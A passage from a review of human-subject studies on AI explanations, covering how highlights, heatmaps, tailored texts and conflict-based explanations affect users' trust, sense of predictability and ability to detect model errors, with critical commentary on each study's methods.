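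The wording of the questions probably matters. Satisfaction with the agent, measured with statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", was almost uncorrelated with test error (−0.07). Ratings of whether the explanations had helped participants understand the cases had a correlation of −0.32 with test error, so those who found the explanations helpful tended to make smaller errors. But participants answered after a test that showed them their error on every case. They may have judged the explanations by how well they had done, so even these ratings can't replace a test of what people learned.

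Ehsan and colleagues' questions about friendliness and second chances resemble the questions about enjoying the agent. We can learn from the robot study which comments people like, but the pension study gives us a reason not to infer from those preferences which comments inform them.

### Adding text to a chart

Ehsan and colleagues suggest combining the explanations, for instance by giving a reason in plain language that the user can expand to see the Q-values behind it, but they did not test this. A related idea is to put a written explanation next to a chart, and language models have made such text easy to produce.

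Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested AI-written explanations of seven charts with 128 people. The charts included SHAP plots, a LIME chart and a heatmap of a circuit board. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, received each chart as a picture, with background on the task and the model being explained, and wrote a text explaining what the chart was, how to read it and what it showed in that case. Every participant rated all seven charts with and without the text.

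On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding increased for all seven charts, most for the heatmap. The gains were slightly larger in an earlier round with 63 other people and an older model, GPT-4o.

The people who reported using explanation tools least gained the most, which fits the idea that trained readers need less help. This finding is shaky, though, because 59% of these online participants said they used such tools at least weekly. That seems very high, and some may have thought the question was about chatbots.

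Truss and colleagues also calculated how much of the gain in trust went together with the gain in perceived understanding:

total gain in trust = (gain in understanding × trust per point of understanding) + remainder

0.255 = (0.351 × 0.682) + 0.016

The figures in brackets account for nearly the whole gain. Both ratings come from single questions about the participant's own impression, so someone who liked the text could have given higher ratings on both. The ratings therefore don't show that people trusted the model more because they had understood it. The researchers say that the calculation doesn't establish a cause, and that a logical-sounding text may have created an illusion of understanding.

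The performance figures in the text may also have raised trust. The language model had instructions to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, so its text about the circuit board reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone read the heatmap, and people who saw only the chart were not given this figure. A fairer comparison would have given both groups the performance figures.

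The same text also warned that the heatmap shows where the model found something unusual, but not why or what kind of defect it is. Readers of charts often miss such limits, as in the experiment where most people drew conclusions that the explanation did not support. Such text could correct them, but Truss and colleagues asked no questions with right or wrong answers, so they can't say whether it did. Participants spent only about 5% longer on the pages with text, a difference that may be due to chance. Either the text saved them time with the chart, or they did not read all of it.

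A written explanation of a chart also depends on the chart's accuracy. The language model receives the chart and some background but doesn't examine the model that made the prediction. If it had received one of the 2020 survey's charts with rearranged feature names, even an accurate description of that chart would have misled the reader about the predictive model.

### Writing for a type of reader

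If students want something to debug and workers want confirmation, another remedy is to write a different explanation for each. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a prototype that tailors explanations of plans assigning tasks to robots and people on a building site or a farm. It distinguishes AI experts, domain experts in finance or administration, and non-experts. For each group, it chooses the level of detail, a technical or casual tone, and whether to use a paragraph, steps or bullet points. A language model then writes the text.

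To test whether the explanations suited their intended readers, the researchers asked five academics with a computer science background to guess which profile each of 72 explanations was written for. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm. Random guessing among the three profiles would give about 33%, so the explanations carried some signs of their audience, but the raters often missed them. Explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise. For the farm, the raters identified only 23.3% of them, compared with 90% of those for AI experts. Vázquez and colleagues suspect that the texts kept too many technical terms, such as "Pareto optimality".

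The test's design may be partly to blame. The 72 texts covered every combination of profile, detail, tone and format, so some explanations for non-experts had a formal, technical tone that COMPASS might never choose for them. The five judges were also computer scientists, who are poorly placed to say what a non-expert or an accountant would find suitable. And recognising a text's intended audience doesn't show that the audience would understand the plan, since a text full of analogies may be obviously meant for laypeople and still confuse them.

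A separate group of 32 people read one explanation, chose the detail, tone and format they preferred, and then received a new version that followed their choices. For the building site, AI experts raised their ratings of these three qualities 21 times and lowered them 10 times. Non-experts raised theirs 16 times and lowered them 13 times, while the four domain experts raised theirs three times and lowered them seven times. With so few people this may mean nothing, but it suggests that stated preferences don't reliably predict what people will like.

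Most of the 32 also reported that the new version helped them understand the plan better. But they had just read another explanation of the same plan, and a second reading can help whatever the style. Vázquez and colleagues had no group that read the original twice, and they did not test anyone's understanding with questions about the plan, such as which robot does the plumbing.

The lack of such a check could matter more for COMPASS than for an ordinary study, because the system learns from users' reactions. In the researchers' demonstration, the totals for paragraphs shown to AI experts went from 29 acceptances and 8 rejections to 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, and the system switched to a step-by-step list. The system uses estimates of the user's attention and understanding, but its objective is to maximise the chance that the user accepts the explanation. If users accept placebic explanations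 as readily as informative ones, this feedback will not lead the system to favour the informative ones.

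## When the output or the accuracy is not what the user expected

COMPASS adapts its text to a type of reader, but the same reader can want different things from an explanation on different occasions. People can read an explanation differently when the model's output or accuracy isn't what they expected, even if their training and task stay the same.

### A meter for the mood of one's own writing

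Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built the E-meter, a web page where people write about an emotional experience while a gauge shows how positive or negative the text is. Because people know how they felt about a recent experience, they can judge whether the gauge is right, which few could do for a model that assesses a stranger's credit.

The model behind the gauge was simple even for its time. It gave each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and updated the gauge whenever the user typed one of them. The researchers had trained it on 6,249 short diary entries whose writers had rated their own moods. It explained only a quarter of the variation in those ratings, and its estimates were off by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It also could not take context into account.

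One version of the page showed only the gauge, and the other also highlighted words in green, orange or red according to their weights. Since the model does little more than add up these weights, the highlights faithfully explain nearly everything it does.

After writing, participants rated how positive their text was and how positive they thought the meter had judged it to be. The researchers used the difference as their measure:

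expectation violation = | user's rating of the text − rating the user thinks the meter gave |

If someone considers her text strongly negative (1) and reads the meter as slightly negative (3), the violation is 2. Nobody stated an expectation beforehand, so the measure assumes that people expected the meter to agree with them.

In the first study, 12 students thought aloud as they wrote. Six saw the highlights from the start, and the other six only after they had finished. Some of those who had only the meter were confused. One suspected that it reacted to tone of voice or moved at random. Another called it inaccurate and untrustworthy, but after seeing the highlights could explain that it had mistakenly counted "my best friend" as positive in a sentence about the friend's arrest. But the highlights made one student doubt a nearly correct theory, that the meter compared the number of positive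 and negative words. "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart," this student said.

The second study tested this pattern on 41 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, each of whom saw only one version. Among people with only the gauge, ratings of the meter's accuracy fell almost in step with expectation violation (a correlation of −0.90). Among those who also had highlights, the correlation was −0.18 and not statistically significant. Springer and Whittaker's regression gives

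perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74 × violation − 1.41 × highlights + 1.06 × violation × highlights

where "highlights" is presumably 1 for people who saw them and 0 for the rest. The formula then predicts these ratings:

| Expectation violation | Gauge only | Gauge and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The highlights lowered ratings among people who agreed with the meter and raised them among people who differed from it by more than about 1.3 points (1.41 / 1.06).

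Springer and Whittaker explain this with theories of conversation. People normally explain something only when it has gone wrong or looks odd, so an explanation that nobody needed may suggest a problem. Participants' comments fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one. People who see only the gauge can judge the meter only by its overall reading. Highlights also let them judge it word by word, and because the meter gets some words right and others wrong, very high and very low ratings move towards the middle. One participant complained that the meter had taken "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled", but also wrote that it had done a good job overall.

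The lower ratings may not have been a bad result. The meter was a weak model, and someone who rated it less highly after seeing it ignore a "not" had learned about a real flaw. Springer and Whittaker suggest highlighting only words that are clearly positive or negative in any context. This might preserve users' confidence, but it would do so by hiding the model's mistakes.

The evidence is also thin. Only 18 people saw the highlights. The researchers did not control who was surprised, and someone who writes "not thrilled" and "not happy" will get both a wrong reading and odd highlights. The standard errors printed for two of the regression's terms don't match their p-values, although the one for the decisive interaction between violation and highlights does.

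Springer and Whittaker relate their findings to Kizilcec's 2016 experiment on trust in an algorithmic interface. In one of Kizilcec's examples, a student in an online course is confident of her work but receives a very low automated score. According to Springer and Whittaker's summary, explaining how the system worked could increase trust, but explaining more could reduce it again, and both effects depended on how far the result violated the person's expectations. If so, a disappointed student has the most need of an explanation, but too much explanation could still reduce her trust.

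### What people ask for after a surprise

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) asked 32 laypeople which explanations they would want in different situations, including when a prediction was unexpected. Participants chose from cards showing forms of explanation such as feature attribution, similar examples and decision rules. The tasks involved house prices, diabetes risk, self-driving cars and bird recognition.

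When a result surprised them, people wanted evidence that could settle the disagreement. One participant would look at similar houses before judging the price again. Another would check whether their own guess appeared among the similar birds, to find out whether the AI was completely unreliable or only needed some improvement.

One participant wanted different explanations in different situations. When the purpose was to learn about birds, they liked feature attribution because it highlighted the most important parts in a simple way. When the AI's answer was unexpected, they did not want highlights and asked for precise text about specific parts of the bird, which could prove the participant wrong. Jin and colleagues also suggest that when the AI and the user disagree, a counterfactual example should compare their answers, which would make it a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense.

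These were reactions to cards and imagined surprises, so they don't show that the requested explanations would help. A study by Cai and others, which Jin and colleagues review, gives a reason for caution. Among 1,150 people who used an online drawing game, those who saw similar drawings felt they understood the AI better and considered it more capable. Counterfactual drawings did not always have this effect, because they exposed the AI's limitations, which a user who has just received a strange answer may need to see.

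### Explanations that begin with the expectation

Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, designed explanations for surprising predictions. A decision tree sorts each case by one feature after another until it reaches an outcome, and the usual explanation lists the features along that path. The researchers' software adds a sentence about what a reader might reasonably have expected instead.

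In one example, a decision tree predicts whether a childcare centre will accept a child with priority, put the child on a waiting list or reject the application. It predicts priority for a child with average health, good current childcare and parents with challenging jobs, even though 54% of all children with good current childcare end up on the waiting list and 11% get priority.

The software looks for such conflicts by comparing probabilities. Here it makes three main comparisons:

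P(waiting list | good childcare) = 54% > P(priority | good childcare) = 11%

P(waiting list | good childcare) = 54% > P(waiting list) = 34%

P(priority | good childcare) = 11% < P(priority) = 32%

Children with good childcare are more likely than applicants in general to be put on the waiting list and less likely to get priority, and the waiting list is their most likely outcome. Anyone who knows these figures could reasonably expect this child to end up there. The explanation therefore begins with the statement that children with good childcare are "a great deal more likely" to be on the waiting list than to get priority. The second part is that, among children whose parents have challenging jobs and whose health is average, those with good childcare are almost certain to get priority. A basic explanation would contain only the second part.

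The software can address four kinds of conflict. Maruf and colleagues tested them with 83 people, most of whom lived in Australia. Half played the director of a childcare centre, and half a sales representative predicting which customers would leave a telecommunications company. For each case, participants saw the relevant statistics and guessed the outcome. They then saw the tree's prediction with a basic explanation and a conflict-based one side by side. The table shows how often they preferred each, leaving out those who chose both or neither:

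| What a reader might not expect | Childcare: conflict-based / basic | Telecom: conflict-based / basic |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted outcome seemed unlikely | 33 / 12 | 46 / 21 |
| A particular other outcome seemed likely | 33 / 13 | 23 / 6 |
| Another outcome seemed likely, and the feature that suggested it had no effect | 38 / 14 | 34 / 31 |
| The outcome was expected, but the feature that suggested it had no effect | 8 / 6 | 14 / 20 |

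People liked the extra sentence when it addressed a surprising outcome. They had no clear preference when the outcome was expected and only a feature's role was surprising.

The participants' own guesses show the same thing. In the telecom cases, they preferred the conflict-based explanations only when the tree's prediction differed from their guess. In the childcare cases, they preferred them either way, but when they had guessed correctly, they thought these explanations contained more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory information than the basic ones.

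Maruf and colleagues conclude that conflict-based explanations are especially valuable when people expected something else. The childcare ratings suggest that this is because the basic explanation becomes less helpful after a surprise, while the conflict-based one stays equally helpful. Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand the AI's reasoning on a five-point scale. They rated the basic explanation 3.20 when they had guessed the outcome and 2.66 when they had not, and the conflict-based explanation 3.61 in both cases.

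This method fits the reader's mental model by starting from what they probably believe, rather than simply agreeing with it. However, the expectation comes from statistics, and Maruf and colleagues stress that they don't claim to address what users actually expect. Participants in the experiment had just read the statistics, so their expectations probably resembled those in the explanations. A real director who knows a child's family might expect the child to get priority for that reason.

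The conflict-based explanations were also twice as long (about 60 words against 29), and participants were not asked questions about how the tree worked. Participants said they were more willing to act on surprising predictions after reading the longer explanations (3.40 against 2.87 for childcare, and 3.25 against 2.83 for telecom). This is an advantage only when the prediction is right. The telecom tree was wrong in about a fifth of its test cases, and a prediction is sometimes surprising because it is wrong. An explanation that resolves the surprise could then lead users to over-rely on a wrong prediction.

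### Classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time

People also form expectations about how often a system is right. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert varied both a system's accuracy and its explanations. Their participants played social media administrators who had to find offensive tweets.

Each person first classified 15 tweets alone. They then classified the same tweets, described to them as "very similar" ones, with a system's answers in view. Nobody told them how accurate the system was, but they could compare its answers with their own judgment. A wrong answer from the system would therefore have violated most people's expectations.

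The researchers used three classifiers. The best one, a neural network, was right on 97% of the test tweets. The middle one added up the weights of the words in a tweet. The researchers had set every weight to 1 or −1, which reduced its accuracy to 76%. For the worst, they trained the neural network on reversed labels, so it classified offensive tweets as harmless and harmless ones as offensive, and was right 3% of the time.

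Participants saw no explanation, a faithful one or an unfaithful one. Both kinds highlighted four words in each tweet. The faithful version highlighted the words that influenced the classifier most, while the unfaithful version highlighted random words. To test whether the highlighted words were sufficient to produce the same answer, the researchers gave the classifiers only those words. The faithful highlights reproduced the original answer 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the classifier, and the random ones 72% to 77%, compared with about half the time for guessing.

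Altogether 286 people gave usable responses, or about 32 for each of the nine combinations. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire of 19 items. They also looked at tweets that a person had first classified correctly and the system got wrong, and counted how often the person switched to the system's answer:

| Accuracy | Explanation | Stated trust | Switched to the system's wrong answer |
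|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random words | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random words | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

The classifier's accuracy had the strongest influence on users' stated trust, and no explanation raised that trust. With the most accurate classifier, users reported less trust when they saw highlights, whether faithful or random, than when they saw none. With the middle classifier, faithful highlights made no difference, but random ones significantly lowered trust. With the least accurate classifier, the explanations had no clear effect.

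Papenmeier and colleagues think people expect a classifier to reason like a human. A correct answer without an explanation doesn't contradict that expectation, but highlights, even faithful ones, can reveal that the classifier relied on words a person would have ignored. E-meter users had a similar experience when they agreed with the gauge and then saw which words it had counted.

People who used the best classifier reported less trust when they saw faithful highlights, but they followed the system into an error much more often than people without an explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made people reflect, while their answers during the task were more automatic. That is possible, but the best classifier made so few mistakes that each person had only about one opportunity to follow it into an error. With some 32 people in a group, the rates of 36% with faithful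 highlights and 6% without an explanation amount to about eleven cases and two cases. The researchers call this measure of behaviour ambiguous and say that it needs validation.

The middle classifier made more mistakes, three or four per person. People switched to its wrong answers about equally often whichever explanation they saw. But random highlights seem to have made people more independent. When the person's first answer and the system's answer were both wrong, the person changed to the right answer 19% of the time with random highlights, compared with 5% without an explanation. People who saw random highlights were also somewhat more likely to abandon a correct answer that the system agreed with (5% against 1%), so they weren't simply thinking more clearly.

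People's sense of a system can depend on whether they agree with it. The worst classifier always gave the opposite answer to the best one, so it was just as predictable. Anyone who noticed the pattern could have reversed its answers and been right 97% of the time. Yet participants rated its predictability at around 2.0, compared with about 3.0 for the best classifier. They seem to have treated its consistent errors as erratic behavior.

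Explanations can also affect estimates of accuracy. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) mentions a 2019 image-classification study by Nourani and others, in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate the system's accuracy compared with plausible ones. An accurate system may therefore seem less accurate than it is if its reasons look strange to people.

The order in which people see a system's strengths and errors could also matter. Someone who sees three mistakes in the first five tweets may distrust every later highlight. None of the experiments described here deliberately put the errors first or last, and several showed their cases in random order. The closest evidence comes from the E-meter students who saw the highlights only after they had finished writing. The highlights reassured a student who had been confused by the gauge but unsettled one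 who had already formed a theory. Two students are too few to establish a rule, but their reactions suggest that an explanation's effect depends partly on what the person has concluded before seeing it.

### Feeling able to predict a system

Papenmeier and colleagues measured perceived predictability with a single item of a trust questionnaire. Schuff and colleagues developed a separate scale for it, because a person can trust a system without being able to predict what it will do next, or distrust it because they can predict it well.

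They began by asking 40 people what it means to understand an AI system or to feel able to predict one. They drew on the answers and on theories of uncertainty to distinguish two reasons a system can be hard to predict. A person may have seen too few of its responses, or the system may behave inconsistently. More observations help with the first problem but not the second, just as someone can know everything about a die and still not know how it will land.

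The researchers wrote 60 statements and cut them to a six-item scale after expert reviews, interviews and a test with 200 people. One item is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." People rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 7, and their score is the average. In the test, the system sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. The researchers varied how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was, and the scores differed accordingly. The scale therefore detects real differences in predictability, at least when people have no view of their own about the right answer.

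Another 200 people saw a system that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It added up published scores for the words, so highlighting the words by score gave a faithful explanation by design. Like the E-meter, it handled negation badly, classing "Wasn't good..." as positive, for example. Each participant saw 20 reviews with the system's answers, half of them wrong. Then, in a test of forward prediction, they had to predict its answers to new sentences such as "I expected it to be better."

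Six groups of 25 people used the same system. Each group was given heatmaps (reviews with the influential words highlighted), bar charts of the words' importance, or no explanation. Half the groups could also type in their own sentences. Two more groups had no explanation and used versions of the system with random noise in the word scores, which made the answers less consistent.

| What changed | Effect on felt predictability | Effect on correct predictions |
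|---|---|---|
| Form of explanation | Higher with heatmaps than with bar charts (p = 0.010) | None found (p = 0.24) |
| Random noise | None found (p = 0.67) | Fewer correct predictions (p < 0.01) |

People felt the system was more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts, but they did not predict it any better. Schuff and colleagues point out that bar charts may have reduced this feeling, perhaps because people underestimate values shown as bars, so the comparison doesn't show that heatmaps increased it. Noise made people's predictions worse, but they did not feel any less able to predict the system.

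The researchers suspect that participants relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive. This would explain why people noticed inconsistency in the system that sorted shapes, where they had no opinion about the right class, but not in the one that classified reviews. It would also explain Papenmeier and colleagues' result for the worst classifier. In both cases, people seem to have assumed the system would do what they would do, and mistaken that assumption for knowing what it would do.

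Schuff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that how predictable a system feels to people predicts how well they anticipate its behavior. The evidence for this is weak. The simple correlation between the two was close to zero (0.05), and a link appeared only in a statistical model that also included trust and several other ratings. In that model, people who trusted the system more predicted it less accurately, possibly because they expected it to give the right answer when it was wrong on half of the examples.

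The finding that explanations did not improve predictions also has limits. The heatmaps and bar charts showed how important a word was, but not whether it made the answer more positive or negative. A reader who saw that "good" mattered in "Wasn't good..." still had to work out that the system had counted it as positive. E-meter users could see this from the colours. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement. But the result agrees with a 2025 meta-analysis by Haag, cited by Schuff and colleagues, which found no significant difference between types of explanation in how much they improved performance on decision tasks.

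### Why the results differ

The experimental results are more consistent for satisfied users than for surprised ones. E-meter users who agreed with the gauge rated it less accurate when they could see the highlights, and users of the 97% classifier reported less trust when they saw an explanation. In Schuff and colleagues' study, heatmaps also lowered trust compared with no explanation (p = 0.004), although that system made many mistakes. Bar charts of the same scores did not lower trust, so the effect may depend on seeing the odd words marked in the sentence.

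The results for surprised users conflict. Highlights raised the ratings given by people who disagreed strongly with the E-meter, but had no such effect on users of the reversed classifier, which was 3% accurate and which they must have disagreed with almost every time. The difference between the tasks may explain part of this conflict. The E-meter could misjudge a text and still get many of its words right, which gave people a reason to excuse it. The reversed classifier gave a plainly wrong answer to nearly every tweet, and highlighting four words could not make up for that.

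How the researchers analysed their data probably matters too. Springer and Whittaker separated people by how surprised they were, while Papenmeier and colleagues averaged over everyone who used the same classifier. If faithful highlights raised some users' trust in the 76% classifier and lowered others', the average could stay at 2.6 despite both effects. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 2008 study of an art recommender in which Cramer and others found no direct effect of transparency on trust. Cramer's team suspected that the explanations helped people but also showed them the system's limits, and that the two effects cancelled out.

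The studies also used different outcome measures. Springer and Whittaker asked one direct question about accuracy. The trust questionnaire in the tweet experiment included items about people's general tendency to trust technology and their attitude to its developers. Highlighting four words is unlikely to change either. Maruf and colleagues asked for opinions of the explanations, and every participant received one, so their results can't show whether explaining a surprising prediction is better than leaving it unexplained. A person could like an explanation for addressing their doubts and still trust the system less because of what the explanation revealed.

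Stakes are a less convincing reason for the conflict, because they were low in all of these experiments. The participants wrote for course credit or a few dollars, sorted tweets for an imaginary company or pretended to run a childcare centre. Springer and Whittaker acknowledge that the E-meter's mistakes had little consequence for its users. Kizilcec's example of a student with a bad grade is closer to a situation where people have something to lose. Such a student has strong motives both to study the explanation and to reject it.

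## Explanations checked against the reader's own reasoning

The people who felt able to predict the restaurant-review classifier had probably been judging the reviews themselves. This is a problem for evaluating explanations by forward prediction, because a participant who knows the right answer can often guess a good model's output without learning anything about the model. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that NLP researchers had overlooked this form of belief bias.

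Psychologists have studied belief bias with short logical arguments. "If all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly" is valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises. But people call it invalid more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly. The bias is stronger under time pressure, and stronger with neutral content than with upsetting content. González and colleagues therefore expect it to be common among online workers, who earn more by hurrying and often read neutral texts such as Wikipedia articles.

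### Predicting a model by answering the question

Their experiment used models that answer a question about a Wikipedia passage by marking a few words in it. The 123 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, marked the words they thought the model had chosen, then saw its actual answer before going on to the next question. The better model was right on about 75% of the questions, so someone who ignored the explanations and answered every question correctly would have predicted about 75% of its outputs.

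To remove this shortcut, the researchers trained another model to mark the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appears, a useless rule for finding answers. This model was right on only about 15% of the questions. For example, when the question is when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, the rule gives "recorded" instead of the 9th century. The researchers also tested both models on passages with added distractor sentences, which tend to cause errors in models but not in people. A participant who marks the true answer when a distractor has led the model to a wrong one is probably relying on their own reading.

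Both models were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. The explanations highlighted the words with the highest scores from one of two feature attribution methods. Plain gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation. They can miss an important word if the output has levelled off, so that a tiny change makes no difference. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging over a whole path of inputs:

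score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for feature i on the path from x′ to x

Here x is the real input and x′ is a reference input, such as an empty text. The table shows how often participants predicted the model's answer, with the share of true answers they marked in brackets:

| Model and passages | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model, ordinary passages | 45% (46%) | 84% (88%) | 79% (81%) |
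| Better model, distractors | 38% (48%) | 52% (35%) | 49% (60%) |
| Useless rule, ordinary passages | 16% (48%) | 58% (22%) | 69% (6%) |
| Useless rule, distractors | 12% (34%) | 63% (18%) | 72% (15%) |

Without explanations, people on ordinary passages gave the true answer three times as often as they gave the rule-following model's answer. They saw the model's real output after every question but still did not work out the rule. Highlights helped considerably.

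Integrated gradients performed better in the usual kind of test, with a good model and ordinary passages, but plain gradients performed better with the useless rule. Distractors alone did not reverse the order, but with them, people who saw plain gradients marked the true answer (60%) more often than the model's answer (49%).

The reversal depends on excluding each person's first 15 of 35 questions. The researchers treated these as practice because accuracy with explanations rose at around that point. If those questions are included, plain gradients lead in all four rows, by 82% to 71% in the usual test and by 64% to 34% for the useless rule on ordinary passages. People seem to take longer to learn to use integrated gradients. The choice of model still changes the size of the gap, from 11 points to 30, but it is less certain that it changes which method does better.

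The bracketed figures also suggest a subtler problem with the usual test, because highlights may help people find the right answer without teaching them how the model works. Participants without explanations marked the true answer only 46% of the time, so they couldn't easily pass by answering the question themselves. With highlights, they marked it 81% to 88% of the time. The true answer was usually the model's answer too, so a high score with a good model could come from finding the right answer or from learning how the model works. Even the results for the useless rule don't prove that people discovered the rule, because the word they had to mark may often have been among the few highlighted ones.

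### Highlights that look right

In another common test, people see explanations from two models and judge which model would perform better. González and colleagues gave 48 people pairs of highlighted passages. When one model was better and the other followed the useless rule, participants chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, not a significant difference. They could choose correctly by picking the model that highlighted sensible words.

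The researchers then replaced the rule-following model with a mediocre one, which scored about 20 points below the better model but answered more as a person would. Participants still chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients, but only 52% of the time with integrated gradients (guessing would give 50%). González and colleagues conclude that people could no longer rely on their beliefs. That conclusion fits the results for integrated gradients better than those for plain gradients, where participants were almost as accurate as before. Half of the comments on plain gradients were still generic, such as saying that one model was wrong.

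In about half of the comments on integrated gradients, readers complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. These complaints are about plausibility. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients were more faithful. If they were, an engineer looking for a fault might have preferred them.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) compared human and machine highlights in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*. They collected 156 explanations from 40 people, who highlighted passages or wrote text in a question-answering task, and then tested human and machine explanations on 136 other people. The human highlights overlapped little with the machine's, and the people who made them had no access to the model's computation. Participants still found the human highlights more helpful for explaining the AI's answers. Pafla and colleagues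 suggest that people judge highlights against their own idea of what is relevant, and they warn of "explanation confirmation bias".

People who were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the AI more did worse at the task. Integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the people who saw them performed best on average. The differences in performance between the types of explanation were not significant, though. The AI was also wrong half the time by design, so trusting it was bound to lower people's performance. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the most trusting participants might have done best.

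### Convincing heatmaps for wrong predictions

Researchers can also keep people from using their knowledge by hiding what the model predicted. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) did this in *HIVE*, a set of tests for explanations of image classifiers. In each test, 50 participants saw a photo of a bird and an explanation of the model's prediction, but not the species name, and decided whether the prediction was correct.

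Two of the methods, GradCAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps of the parts of the photo that counted towards the prediction. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of the photo with parts of earlier photos.

| Method | Correct predictions people found convincing | Incorrect predictions people found convincing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
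| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |

The ratio in the last column is a likelihood ratio. It shows how strongly a reader should take their own feeling of being convinced as evidence that the prediction is right. As an illustration, suppose someone believes with a probability of 0.70 that the model is right about a particular bird, and then finds the GradCAM heatmap convincing. Bayes' rule gives

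new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (0.70 / 0.30) × 1.08 = 2.51

which is a probability of 2.51 / 3.51, or about 0.715. The heatmap should hardly change the person's mind. An unconvincing heatmap should lower the probability to about 0.66, and a convincing ProtoPNet explanation should raise it to about 0.76. These numbers describe an average reader, and the participants' accuracy varied widely, so some individuals may have been better judges than this.

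Kim and colleagues call their result confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This differs from belief bias about the answer, because the participants had no species name to agree or disagree with. If they brought a belief to the task, it was that the system is usually right. The experiment shows that the heatmaps did little to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, but it does not show that the heatmaps caused the high level of acceptance. No group judged the predictions without explanations, since people would then have had nothing to go on, and the participants might have accepted two thirds of a computer's predictions even without explanations.

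In a harder test, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photo, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one, so they could no longer succeed by accepting everything. With GradCAM heatmaps, they picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. They did much better when asked which of the four the model had chosen, identifying its choice 53.6% of the time even when it was wrong. The heatmaps gave people some information about what the model did, but almost none about whether it was mistaken.

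Participants still valued explanations. On average, a model without explanations had to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for them to prefer it in a low-risk setting, and 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one. Giving up that much accuracy for explanations would be a bad choice for anyone who wants them in order to catch errors.

### What an explanation can add

An explanation is usually computed from information that is already available. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) show in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that if a fixed procedure computes an explanation from the input and the model's prediction, an ideal reasoner who already has both learns nothing more from the explanation about the fact that matters for a decision, such as whether a patient has a disease.

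The derivation is short. Bayes' rule says

P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ) × P(z | x, ŷ, s) / P(z | x, ŷ)

Once x and ŷ are known, only one explanation is possible. Both probabilities of z on the right are therefore 1, which leaves

P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

The explanation doesn't change the reasoner's beliefs, so it doesn't change the best action or its expected payoff. Guo and colleagues prove this using Blackwell's theorem on comparing sources of information. They add that even the prediction is redundant if the reasoner has all the model's inputs.

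This ideal reasoner knows how often each combination of features goes with the disease, and it always chooses the best action. Doctors know far less, and they can overlook things or miscalculate. An explanation can help them only by making up for these limits.

One of Guo and colleagues' examples assigns a payoff of 1 to a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 to an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 to doing no biopsy. A biopsy is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 50%. Suppose the information in an X-ray implies a probability of 60%, but a tired doctor overlooks an enlarged heart, estimates 40% and orders no biopsy. Her payoff is 0.5, although a biopsy would have had an expected payoff of 0.6. A heatmap that draws her attention to the heart could raise her expected payoff by 0.1, but it couldn't help someone who doesn't know what an enlarged heart means.

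Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) make a related argument in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They imagine an alien who has to sort texts by topic but understands no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of characters with sport, but not whether the model is right about this. Explanations derived only from the model can therefore improve people's understanding of the model, but not of the task or the model's errors, unless people add their own knowledge. People who tried to identify unnamed birds from heatmaps were in much the same position. They often found the model's choice but couldn't tell when it was wrong.

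According to this account, two kinds of knowledge help readers catch errors. The first is knowledge of relevance, which makes a reader suspicious when an explanation includes a feature that shouldn't count, such as race. The second is knowledge of mechanism, or how a feature should affect the outcome. If an explanation shows that more education raised a defendant's predicted risk, the reader can object to the direction of the effect even though education is relevant.

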